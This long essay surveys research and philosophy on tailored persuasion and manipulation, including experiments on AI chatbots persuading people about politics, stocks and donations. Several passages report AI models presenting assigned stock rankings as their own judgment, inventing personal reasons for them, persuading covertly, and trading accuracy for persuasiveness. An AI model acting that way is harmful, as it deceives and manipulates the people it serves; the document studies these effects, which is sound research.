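The broker knew how the fund had performed, but *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) considers a persuader who has to speak before he knows what the listener will see. He can't fit one account to the facts, so he supplies several, expecting the facts to lead the listener to the one that suits the persuader.

Her main example is a politician, Bob, who wants voters to regard him as the rightful president whatever the reported result. The official account is that errors are rare, so the rightful winner is reported as the winner 99% of the time. Bob's party spreads a second account, in which the system is rigged against him. Under that account, he has only a 1% chance of being reported as the winner if he is the rightful winner, and a 50% chance if he isn't.

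A voter might be 70% sure beforehand that Bob will be the rightful winner. If he is reported to have won, the official account fits better, and she becomes almost certain that he is the rightful winner. If he is reported to have lost, the rigging account fits better, because it makes that result 84% likely and the official account makes it only 30% likely. Her confidence that he rightfully won then rises to 82%. A voter who starts at 30% suspects a rigged count if Bob wins and accepts the count if he loses, so her confidence in him falls either way. Hearing the same two accounts therefore drives these voters further apart, whichever result is reported.

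A listener who used only one account couldn't increase her belief in Bob after both a win and a loss. If a win would raise it, a loss would have to lower it. The trick depends on her switching between accounts without noticing that they contradict each other, which means at most one of them is true.

A set of accounts can push people only so far. Aina finds that when there are two possible states of the world and two possible results, people whose starting belief is nearest 50% are the most open to manipulation. Someone at exactly 50% can end up believing anything. She also works out how much a persuader gains from having a profile of the listener. In her example, a financial adviser tells investors both that early success predicts later success and that what goes down must come up. Optimistic investors then put all their money into his preferred option whatever they know about past returns,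 so he would gain nothing by finding out what they know. The same two stories make pessimists invest nothing, so he needs different stories for them and would benefit from learning what each one has seen.

### Testing whether people fall for it

*Narrative Persuasion* (Barron and Fries, 2024) tested these ideas with people playing advisers and investors. Both saw whether an imaginary company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success had been constant before the change and constant after it. The investor had to estimate the chance of success under the new chief executive. The adviser sent the investor a message saying when the change had happened and what the chance of success was before and after it.

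Some advisers earned more if the investor's estimate was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low. Investors didn't know which kind of adviser they had. In one example, the chief executive actually changes in year 6, and the chance of success falls from 66% to 50%. An adviser who wants a high estimate could say that the change came in year 3 and that the chance rose from 33% to 72%, which credits the new chief executive with successes from before the true change.

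Advisers did adjust their stories in this way, and investors with a biased adviser ended up further from the truth than those whose adviser was rewarded for accuracy. This was true even when investors knew that the adviser had no more information than they did. When investors had to choose between an adviser's account and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Stories that fitted the data better were more persuasive, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory predicts.

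Barron and Fries also tested whether three changes to the set-up would make investors harder to mislead, but none moved the average investor closer to the truth. Competition worked somewhat better, because advisers who faced a rival account that fitted the data well had to keep their own story plausible and so made less biased claims.

The experiment only partly tests steering people with the truth, because the ten years of results were accurate but advisers could say whatever they liked about the chief executive. It also gave investors an unusually hard task, since ten successes and failures fit many stories and investors couldn't look anything else up. People asking why a program turned them down are often in a similar position, with even less data.

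### One refusal, several explanations

Suppose the bereaved woman applies for free transport. The program adds 0.02 for every mile between her home and the hospital and 0.04 for every year of her age over 65, then subtracts 0.10 if a car is registered at her address. She is 74 and lives eight miles away, which gives her 0.52. A car is registered at her address, so her score drops to 0.42 and her application is refused.

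The office could truthfully tell her any of these things:

- She would have qualified if she were two years older.
- She would have qualified if she lived four miles further away.
- She would have qualified if there were no car at her address.

The car belonged to the relative who died, and the family has sold it. If the office mentions the car, she can get the refusal overturned with one phone call, but if it mentions her age instead, she will probably wait two years. Like Kenji, the job applicant in Huang and Grote's example, she needs to know one particular fact in order to object, and the office can give her a true explanation that leaves it out.

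The office can't choose between true explanations just by asking which factor mattered most, because the answer depends on whom it compares her with, and more than one comparison can be correct. Compared with an 80-year-old applicant who has no car and lives equally far away, she loses 0.24 for her age and 0.10 for having a car, so age looks like the main reason. Compared with a 40-year-old resident who has a car, she gains 0.36 for her age, and the car makes no difference.

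Real systems may use hundreds of inputs, and the people who run them often rely on separate software to explain the systems' decisions afterwards. Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that such explanations are too ambiguous to rely on when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. The provider can choose an explanation that serves its own ends, and the recipient has no agreed right answer to check it against.

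In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (2023), Zhou and Joachims built a system to defend the decisions of another, deliberately discriminatory system. When the people affected couldn't share their cases, the system could give most of them a justification that they could verify and that didn't reveal the discrimination. When everyone's justifications were public, they often contradicted each other. But that didn't prove bad faith, because an honest explainer's short justifications of a complicated system can too.

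Comparing notes would therefore help the transport applicants less than it would help Pat. If the office tells one of them that she is too young and another that he lives too close, both statements may be accurate, and neither person learns that the office didn't mention the cars. It would be better to ask for all the inputs that counted and what the program recorded for each. Three inputs would make a short list. With hundreds, somebody would again have to choose what to mention, and it would make sense to start with the inputs the applicant might be able to show are wrong.

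### Anna, Bob and the fact she left out

The transport office had a selfish reason to hide the car. The harder case is an explainer who leaves out a true fact because she sincerely believes it would mislead the listener.

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes two people, Anna and Bob, discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and she believes a well-informed person would agree with her.

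Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions. Anna rationally manipulates Bob if (1) she is trying to persuade him of something, (2) she believes that it is true and justified, (3) she knows a fact that he might take as important evidence against it, (4) she deliberately leaves that fact out because she fears it would mislead him, and (5) he has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out. The fourth condition excludes someone who runs out of time or puts her best evidence first, but not someone who buries the awkward fact in small print so that nobody will notice it. The fifth excludes lawyers and salespeople, since everyone expects them to present one side.

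Breakey gives three reasons for thinking that Anna wrongs Bob. He hasn't agreed to a conversation in which she filters the evidence, and her method would stop working if he knew about it. She also steers him instead of treating him as someone who can think, so he never gets the chance to make the mistake and learn from it. Finally, the choices he bases on his new belief are less his own. Breakey adds that Anna might be wrong about abortion, in which case she has also hidden her error from Bob, who could have corrected it.

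Anna could reply that true beliefs are valuable, and that on some subjects a great deal depends on them. She could add that advertisers sway people with jingles and attractive models, which seems no more respectful than leaving out a fact, and that Bob is an adult who can look things up. Breakey answers that people can recognize a jingle as persuasion and discount it, whereas Bob can't correct for evidence he doesn't know is missing, and has no reason to look for it. He accepts that an emergency might justify what Anna does, but says that good consequences don't normally entitle us to override someone's consent.

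Breakey discusses two philosophers, Alvin Goldman and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defend a broader practice called epistemic paternalism. It means controlling what information people get, without consulting them, to make their beliefs more accurate. One of their examples is the rule that keeps a defendant's past misconduct from a jury, because jurors might give it too much weight. The rule is easy to defend, but it doesn't show that Anna may do the same thing in secret, because jurors know the rule exists and presumably want to reach the right verdict.

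Stephen John's argument about climate science is a stronger challenge. As Breakey reports it, John thinks most people have an idealised picture of science, so respectable practices, such as leaving out certain data sets, look like cheating to them. Learning about these practices would make them doubt true findings, so John concludes that scientists have an ethical reason not to disclose them. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as things to manage, and that hiding normal practice may strengthen the false picture that caused the problem. People who discover the concealment also have a new and much better reason for distrust.

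John is probably right that the full story would sometimes leave more people with a false belief, at least for a while. An explainer who cares only about how many people believe the truth this year might well side with him. But his argument works only if the omission stays secret and the explainer is right about both the conclusion and how listeners will react. An institution explaining its own decision takes a risk in assuming all this, because it has an obvious motive to believe that the awkward facts are misleading.

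The city could easily end up in Anna's position. The expected 9 deaths per 1,000 already include any that the longer journey causes. An official might leave the journey out of the bereaved woman's letter, worried that she will read "25 minutes" and count the danger twice. The official would be sincere, and even right about the double counting. But the woman expects a letter from the city to mention something that important. One more sentence could tell her about the journey and explain that the 9 deaths already allow for it. She might still object, because the figure doesn't cover what it is like to wait in the back of an ambulance with someone you love.

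Breakey makes an allowance for authors who write for the general public, because they can't address every reader's particular concerns. A city can claim that allowance if it sends everyone the same letter, but mostly can't once it has built a profile of the woman, because it then knows which fact would matter to her. If her letter leaves that fact out, the city can't say it was writing for everyone.

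## How much tailoring adds to persuasion

A city that profiles its residents presumably expects the profiles to make its letters more convincing. Campaigns buy voter data on the same assumption, and much of the alarm about microtargeting depends on it. The assumption used to be hard to test because someone had to write a separate message for every kind of person. A language model can now write these messages in seconds, and since 2024 researchers have compared tailored AI messages with generic ones in several large trials.

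### The right comparison

Suppose the city randomly sorts its residents into four groups and then asks whether they support closing the clinic. Support is 40% among people who got no letter, 43% among those who got a dull generic letter, 46% among those who got a good generic letter, and 47% among those who got an equally good letter tailored to them. The city could truthfully report that its tailored letters raised support by 7 points, but the good generic letters raised it by 6. If the city had compared the tailored letter only with the dull one, it would have credited tailoring with 4 points instead of 1.

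Comparing a tailored AI with a human also makes it hard to isolate the effect of tailoring. The best-known result in favour of tailoring comes from short online debates that Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025. The odds that people moved toward their opponent's view were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their demographic profile than when it was a human without it. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if the human had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4's chance would be about 64%. GPT-4 might have beaten the human debaters without any profile, so we can't tell from this figure how much the profile contributed.

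*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a chatbot tailored its answers to every participant's political preferences. A later analysis identified tailoring as the chatbot's most effective strategy, but the experiments had no untailored answers for comparison. A fourth experiment gave some participants untailored answers and found no significant difference in persuasion.

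### Trials of political messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and generic messages in a study of 8,587 people. Participants gave details about themselves and their politics, and GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues with or without using those details. The generic messages shifted opinion by 6.20 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Changing which personal details GPT-4 used, or how many, made no difference.

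*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared single messages with conversations in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on what schools should teach with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting view. Some people read a generic message, some read a tailored one, and others had a six-turn conversation in which the AI either argued directly or asked questions meant to help them find their own reasons to change. The generic message did about as well as the tailored message and the direct argument, although the researchers had expected it to do worst. The questioning approach was often the weakest. Most shifts were between 2.5 and 4 points.

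These experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. Any benefit may have been small because GPT-4 made much the same case with or without a profile, though it presented that case differently. When Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence, the summaries for generic and tailored messages overlapped heavily.

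The largest trial could detect much smaller effects. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers tailored the conversations in three ways:

- They gave the AI the participant's opinion and the reasons for it.
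- They trained models on earlier conversations that came with personal details, such as age and party.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of details, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

On average, tailoring added 0.43 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence added far more persuasion than a profile did. Conversations with this instruction shifted opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to use moral reframing did worse than that basic one. Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. By that rough measure, a profile added about as much as one or two extra claims.

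Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the AI's claims and found that the training and instructions that made it more persuasive also made it less accurate. According to the London School of Economics summary *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, arguments tended to be less accurate the more information they contained. So the fact-heavy approach, which added more persuasion than tailoring did, may not be honest, and an AI can still mislead a listener it knows nothing about.

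The 0.43 points also understate how much these conversations adapted to people, because even an AI with no profile could answer whatever objections participants raised. The trial measured only what advance information about a person adds to a conversation that already responds to them. A campaign might still want the extra 0.43 points, since pasting a profile into an AI's instructions takes little effort.

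### Donations and advertisements

People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so they might respond differently when asked to give away money. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested this in two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant had a 10-cent bonus to keep or divide among six cancer charities, each of which made its appeal in a short social media post. Participants saw generic posts, posts written for people of their age, sex, politics and religiosity, and posts written for people unlike them. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and humans wrote the rest.

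In the first experiment, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, while posts tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The researchers reused the AI posts in the second experiment but recruited new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for raising the most. The new writers might explain the different result, but the gain from tailoring didn't differ detectably between human and AI posts.

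The charities were also competing for the same 10 cents. A tailored post could have gained money by drawing it away from the five other posts on the page, so the experiment doesn't show that tailoring makes people more generous overall.

Tailoring hasn't clearly helped in live advertising either. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, used three AI models to write advertisements for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms. They tried adapting the tone, adding themes the audience might care about, and stressing different parts of the source material. None of these strategies significantly increased engagement compared with untailored ads, and some reduced it for certain groups. Survey ratings of an ad's appeal were sometimes a poor guide to how people behaved.

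Wording aimed at a group also shifted delivery of the ads toward that group by up to 8%, even when the researchers hadn't told Meta whom to target. As in the Facebook campaigns of 2017, a tailored ad and a generic one may reach somewhat different people, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Same stocks, same advice, different reasons

The strongest evidence that tailoring can matter comes from an experiment on investment advice in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, September 2026). The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. Participants saw figures from real companies, with the names hidden, and one argument for and one against investing in each. The researchers chose companies that were about equally attractive, and participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders.

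Each participant then discussed the stocks with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes and ranked them again. Before the conversation, the researchers' software had assigned the AI one of the six rankings to defend, regardless of the participant's own ranking. The AI presented the assigned ranking as its own judgment. It always gave its arguments in the same order and could use only the company information the participant had already seen.

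The researchers varied two kinds of tailoring separately. For half the participants, the AI matched its style to their personality, so an extravert might get exclamation marks and emojis. For half, it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, and every reply had to connect the stocks to a fact about the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household. Each of the four combinations, including no tailoring at all, had 60 participants. According to another AI's analysis of the transcripts, the conversations covered about the same amount of evidence with and without tailoring.

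The table compares the 120 people who got each kind of tailoring with the 120 who didn't. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places the stocks would have to move to turn one ranking into the other, with a maximum of 4.

| Outcome | Untailored arguments | Tailored arguments | Plain style | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
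| Average move toward the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
| Trusted the AI to perform well (0 to 7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |

Tailored arguments made people much more likely to change their ranking and moved them further toward the AI's ranking. Matching the AI's style had no reliable effect. More people changed their ranking when the style matched, but this result wasn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of things the researchers tested, and matching didn't move people any closer to the AI's ranking.

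People who got tailored arguments didn't think the AI was more intelligent, trustworthy or likeable, or that its advice was better, so a company that monitored only user satisfaction would have missed the effect. They noticed the tailoring and reported feeling more influenced, but noticing it didn't cancel its effect. Openly stating an AI's persuasive aim may do more to counter the effect, as *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found with 1,500 people.

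This is troubling because the AI could find a personal reason for whichever ranking it had to defend. It might have told a nurse with two children that a family like hers needed the stability of company A. If the software had assigned it a different ranking, it would have told her why her family needed company C. Her personal details made the advice sound suited to her, though they had played no part in choosing it. The city would do the same if it told the man who values loyalty that the nurses were staying together, as though that were why the clinic closed.

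Some of the results are less alarming. Tailoring increased the total change in people's rankings by 0.70 places, but increased movement toward the AI's ranking by only 0.50. So some of the extra change was in other directions, perhaps because thinking about their own circumstances gave people reasons the AI hadn't intended. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each stock, from 0 to 100, and tailoring had no detectable effect on these ratings. The AI's top stock gained 27.4 points on its bottom stock without tailored arguments and 27.6 with them. It is odd that tailoring changed the rankings but not the ratings. The rankings may have been easy to change because the companies were so similar.

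Nobody's money was at stake, and everyone decided right after a single conversation. The researchers also combined many personal details, so they can't tell which ones mattered. It would help to repeat the experiment with an AI that mentioned people's jobs and families without connecting them to the stocks. If that AI persuaded people equally well, the effect would come from attention to the person, not a better-fitting argument.

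The situation is already realistic. Rahman and colleagues note that in June 2026 ChatGPT introduced a feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" for it to use in later advice.

### When personal details get in the way

Yazan and colleagues also gave everyone the same arguments but found that personal references could weaken them. They asked 407 people in Britain to imagine a city that plans to build flood barriers. Experts recommend that the city set aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to an assistant, again based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

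Some participants got explanations built around their work, studies or hobbies. A baker, for example, might have read a comparison between flood forecasts and oven temperatures. Others got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

The plain assistant without personal references lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only personal references, or only warmth, reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding both made the assistant about as persuasive as the plain version. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a personal reference may fit a friendly assistant but seem out of place in a neutral one, though they didn't test this.

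Decisions hardly differed between the groups. In each one, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. A generic AI with a few prepared opinions was enough to turn most of them against the experts, at least on an imaginary project.

People may also react differently to a tailored AI once they get used to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about them, one had access to their previous conversations, and one had a profile based on a long questionnaire. As the days went by, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful, but the change was the same for all three versions.

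After the first conversation, people with either tailored version of the chatbot were less inclined to take its advice, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially for the version with the questionnaire. The instructions to personalise replies may have put people off. The version with a memory already had those instructions on the first day, when it had nothing to remember and so could not have put people off by knowing too much about them.

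This experiment measured how willing people were to take advice in general, while the stock experiment measured whether they moved toward a position the AI had to defend. So this experiment can't show whether five days with a tailored AI would make someone easier to steer. It does suggest that a single session can overstate or understate how strongly people respond to tailoring.

### Why the results differ

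The kind of personal detail used probably explains why tailored arguments worked for stocks but not for flood barriers. Both experiments used GPT-5.4, so better technology can't explain the difference. A person's income, age and household are good reasons to prefer a safer or riskier investment. A hobby has nothing to do with the cost of a flood, so an analogy drawn from it makes an answer longer without giving any new reason to reject the budget. Personal references added about 21 words to the flood assistant's replies, and Yazan and colleagues think this padding may have diluted its arguments.

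Political profiles probably fall in between. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes Conservative might help an AI choose which argument for lower taxes to put first, but the best argument for a 45-year-old Conservative may also be the best for most other people. The similar summaries in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues fit this explanation.

How much tailoring adds also depends on how persuasive the generic version is. In the largest political trial, an AI without a profile could use any facts and already shifted opinion by around 8 to 10 points, which left less for tailoring to add. The stock adviser couldn't introduce new facts, so its main way of becoming more persuasive was to make the existing ones seem more relevant. A persuader with no new evidence may therefore gain more from a profile than one who still has some to offer.

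People are probably also easier to sway when several answers are defensible. Someone choosing between three similar stocks can change her mind without admitting she was wrong, whereas someone who has opposed immigration for years would have to give up a long-held position. But an open question isn't enough by itself. Personal references didn't help with the flood budget, even though it also had no right answer and participants had no earlier opinion to defend.

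The outcomes also differ, which makes the effects look further apart than they are. The rise from 35.0% to 59.2% counts everyone who changed the order of the stocks, however slight their preference, while the rise of 0.43 points is an average change on a scale of agreement. In the stock experiment, the average movement toward the AI's ranking increased by about a third of a standard deviation. That is still substantial, but it comes from 240 people and a single task, while the political result comes from tens of thousands of people and hundreds of issues.

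This explanation is provisional because no experiment has yet varied all of these things together, but researchers could test its predictions. In the flood experiment, for example, telling people how the budget would affect their own street should persuade them more than an analogy from their hobby. The explanation also suggests that a profile would add little to a letter from the city full of new facts about the clinic. A profile might add more if the city asked residents to choose between two equally reasonable bus routes to the hospital and privately preferred the cheaper one.

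### Facts, speed and attention

If profiles usually add so little, something else must explain why AI systems persuade so well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Persuasiveness also varied by model, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

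Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with much stronger human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. In text conversations, the AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still shifted opinion by 4.1 points more.

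The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to roughly human length and speed. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is good evidence that the AI's lead came from the amount of information it gave, though limiting length and speed changes more than the number of facts.

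The human persuaders also said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. The persuaders chose their own approach, so this isn't a clean test of tailoring, but it gives no sign that skilled people do better by appealing to the listener's values.

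An AI can exploit people without a profile of them by making more claims than they can check. Someone who receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt that the other side had lied.

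Most of the effect wore off. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. To get lasting results, a campaign would have to hold repeated conversations with people willing to keep listening.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't translated into persuasion in the real world. Evidence could be lacking partly because nobody has looked in the right places, since people who run covert campaigns don't publish their results. But Kalla's eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot is a direct test, and it supports Tadepalli's argument.

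In that experiment, eight weeks of covert arguments moved people's views less than a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Kalla concludes that most studies probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they require participants to talk with a chatbot, which people outside an experiment can decline to do.

The covert chatbot had to know which side each person was on, but Kalla didn't compare it with one that lacked this information, so we can't learn much about tailoring itself from the result. It does show how much persuasion depends on having someone's attention. Most people never argue about economic policy with a chatbot, but the three residents have written to the city to ask why their clinic is closing, and they will read the answer closely.

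## Where accounts of manipulation draw the line

Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell manipulation from fair persuasion, and most depend on the explainer's method or motives rather than on how well the message works. Sending the nurse honest statistics would be fair even if they changed her mind completely. Trying to frighten the bereaved woman would be wrong even if she threw the city's letter away.

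Six letters will help to compare these accounts. Nothing in any of them is literally false.

- The nurse's letter explains how the planners arrived at the 12 and the 9.
- One letter to the man who values loyalty opens with the lives the hospital will save among his neighbours. Saving lives was one of the city's real reasons, and the city has checked that the figure holds for his streets.
- A different letter to him opens with the nurses who will stay together as a team, as though this were why the clinic closed. It played no part in the decision.
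- The bereaved woman's letter opens with "Three more patients in every thousand will die if the clinic stays". The city sends it in the week when its profile suggests she is at her lowest.
- A letter to people who are likely to object gives both death rates and the saving but leaves out the longer journey.
- The same people get the same letter with one more sentence: "We have left out the change in travel time because we think it would mislead you."

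Only the letters to people who are likely to object leave anything out. The others go on to give everything in the generic version.

### Too little reflection

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that an attempt to influence someone is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their ability to reflect and deliberate. An example from his *Manipulation* (2025) shows the appeal of this test. In 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their feeds for a week. Those who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. Nobody had given them a reason to feel better or worse, so they had nothing to think over and accept or reject.

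The letter about loss is similar. The bereaved woman gets all the figures, but the city is counting on fear to sway her before she thinks about them. Having to word the figures somehow and post the letter on some day doesn't excuse the city for exploiting her fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. That doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door.

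The test depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". People dress up for interviews without inviting anyone to reflect on their clothes, and photographs of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet tell most smokers nothing new. One could reply that the photographs increase reflection by making a smoker think about a risk he would rather ignore. That seems right, but only because we already have a view about which risks deserve his attention. Sunstein doubts that a single definition can cover every case.

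A manipulator can also let people reflect as carefully as they like. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines Jacques, who has concluded after long thought that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. He believes in God, so he carries on. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the best available arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Without any interference from James, Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself.

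Perhaps Jacques went wrong somewhere, since suicide isn't a sensible response to a philosophical argument. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a case that avoids this reply. A politician who doesn't care about the environment notices that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters hold a reasonable view for good reasons, but Klenk still thinks she has manipulated them. Not everyone will agree. If she did wrong them, she did so by misleading them about herself, much as the letter about the nurses misleads the man about why the clinic closed.

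### The explainer's own standards

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that people who manipulate someone by lying, tempting, sulking or playing on jealousy are all trying to lead that person astray. In his view, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to their decision. Their desires should match their own judgement about what they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. On his account, manipulating someone means trying to make her fall short of standards like these.

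The relevant standards are the ones the influencer thinks are right for the person being influenced. Noggle modelled this on lying. Someone who says what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying.

This separates appeals to emotion that look alike. Someone who vividly describes starving children because he thinks they deserve more sympathy than his listener feels isn't manipulating her. But suppose Jill fears losing her job, and her partner Jack brings it up while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Jack is manipulating her, because he knows her job has nothing to do with the holidays. The city does much the same to the bereaved woman when it times its letter to catch her at her lowest. An official who thought people worry too little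 about emergency deaths could use the same opening line on an ordinary day without manipulating anyone.

Deliberate silence can also be manipulative on this account. If officials think the longer journey is relevant and leave it out anyway, they are trying to keep people from attending to a relevant truth.

Sincere people escape the charge of manipulation rather easily on this account. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he thinks are justified is not a manipulator, but replies that we can condemn him for his racism, which may be worse than manipulation. That reply works less well for an official who has talked himself into believing that the journey doesn't matter, because this belief is no great moral failing, even though it happens to suit his employer. Breakey's Anna, who hid awkward facts from Bob because she sincerely thought they would mislead him, seems to escape the charge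 too.

Pressure is another difficulty. Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat what he has cooked. He isn't obviously trying to give her a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Noggle broadened his account in a 2025 book to deal with cases like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which he also wrote, the account now defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief or feeling, or akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement about what is best. This definition fits a parent who gives in to nagging and regrets it at once, but it fits the wife less well, since eating a bad dinner to stop her husband from hurting himself may be a sensible choice.

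### Whatever works

Klenk thinks the mistake is usually a side effect. Manipulators want a vote, a sale or some peace and quiet, and they use whatever will get it. Klenk faults them for being careless about whether their method reveals reasons to the listener, that is, whether it helps her see what supports a choice and choose on that basis. Gorin takes a related view in later work, describing manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

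Klenk sets out two conditions that a fair persuader meets:

1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the listener, the persuader would have chosen a different one.
2. The method he chose does reveal reasons to her.

Anyone who fails either condition is manipulating. The politician with the environmental arguments fails the first, because she would have used a jingle if it had won more votes. The city could fail it even with the nurse, if officials sent her statistics only because statistics tend to keep nurses quiet. In that case, they would presumably have sent chocolates if chocolates had worked better.

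A fair persuader doesn't have to share the listener's goals, or even care about them. In another of Klenk's examples, a marketer puts up a poster that sets out the real benefits of a new medicine, and he needn't care what becomes of the people who walk past it. By the same reasoning, the city may want the residents to accept the closure, as long as it wants them to do so because they see the reasons.

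This account has a practical advantage, because institutions often leave evidence of what they would have done otherwise. If the city tested ten letters and chose the one that drew the fewest objections, without checking which one people understood best, its records would show that it cared more about avoiding objections than about being understood.

Taken literally, the second condition is too broad. A well-meaning teacher whose explanation baffles the class hasn't revealed any reasons, but she isn't manipulating anyone. Klenk also writes of *attempting* to pick a method that reveals reasons, which avoids the problem. Much of ordinary life still counts as manipulation on his account. Parents often just want a toddler to get into the car, and lovers charm each other without setting out their reasons. Klenk accepts this and says that manipulation is wrong only in settings where people owe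 one another reasons. A city clearly owes reasons to residents who have asked why their clinic is closing.

### Influence that people can't see

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They were writing about information technology, which lets a company look for a person's weak spots in her data and use them without her noticing. A listener who can't see what a speaker is doing loses some control over her own decision, because she doesn't know there is any reason to argue, discount what he says or walk away.

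Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, since they are obvious and most people consider them manipulative. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator still hides his intention, or at least keeps it deniable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and is open about what she wants. It seems better to treat hiding as one common way to manipulate people, and an especially important one where profiles are involved, because each resident sees only his or her own letter.

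Hidden influence is not always manipulative either. A teacher who quietly gives a struggling pupil easier examples influences him without his noticing, and telling him might only embarrass him. So it also matters whether the influence exploits a weakness, and the teacher is trying to help the pupil overcome his.

### Unfair advantage

Exploitation differs from manipulation because it concerns what the stronger party gains. In an English case from 1903, a ship in danger needed help from a tug, whose master demanded £1,000 "or no rope", and the ship's captain agreed. He understood the offer and was better off accepting it than refusing, but the court set the agreement aside and awarded £200 instead. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that one person can take unfair advantage of another even when both gain.

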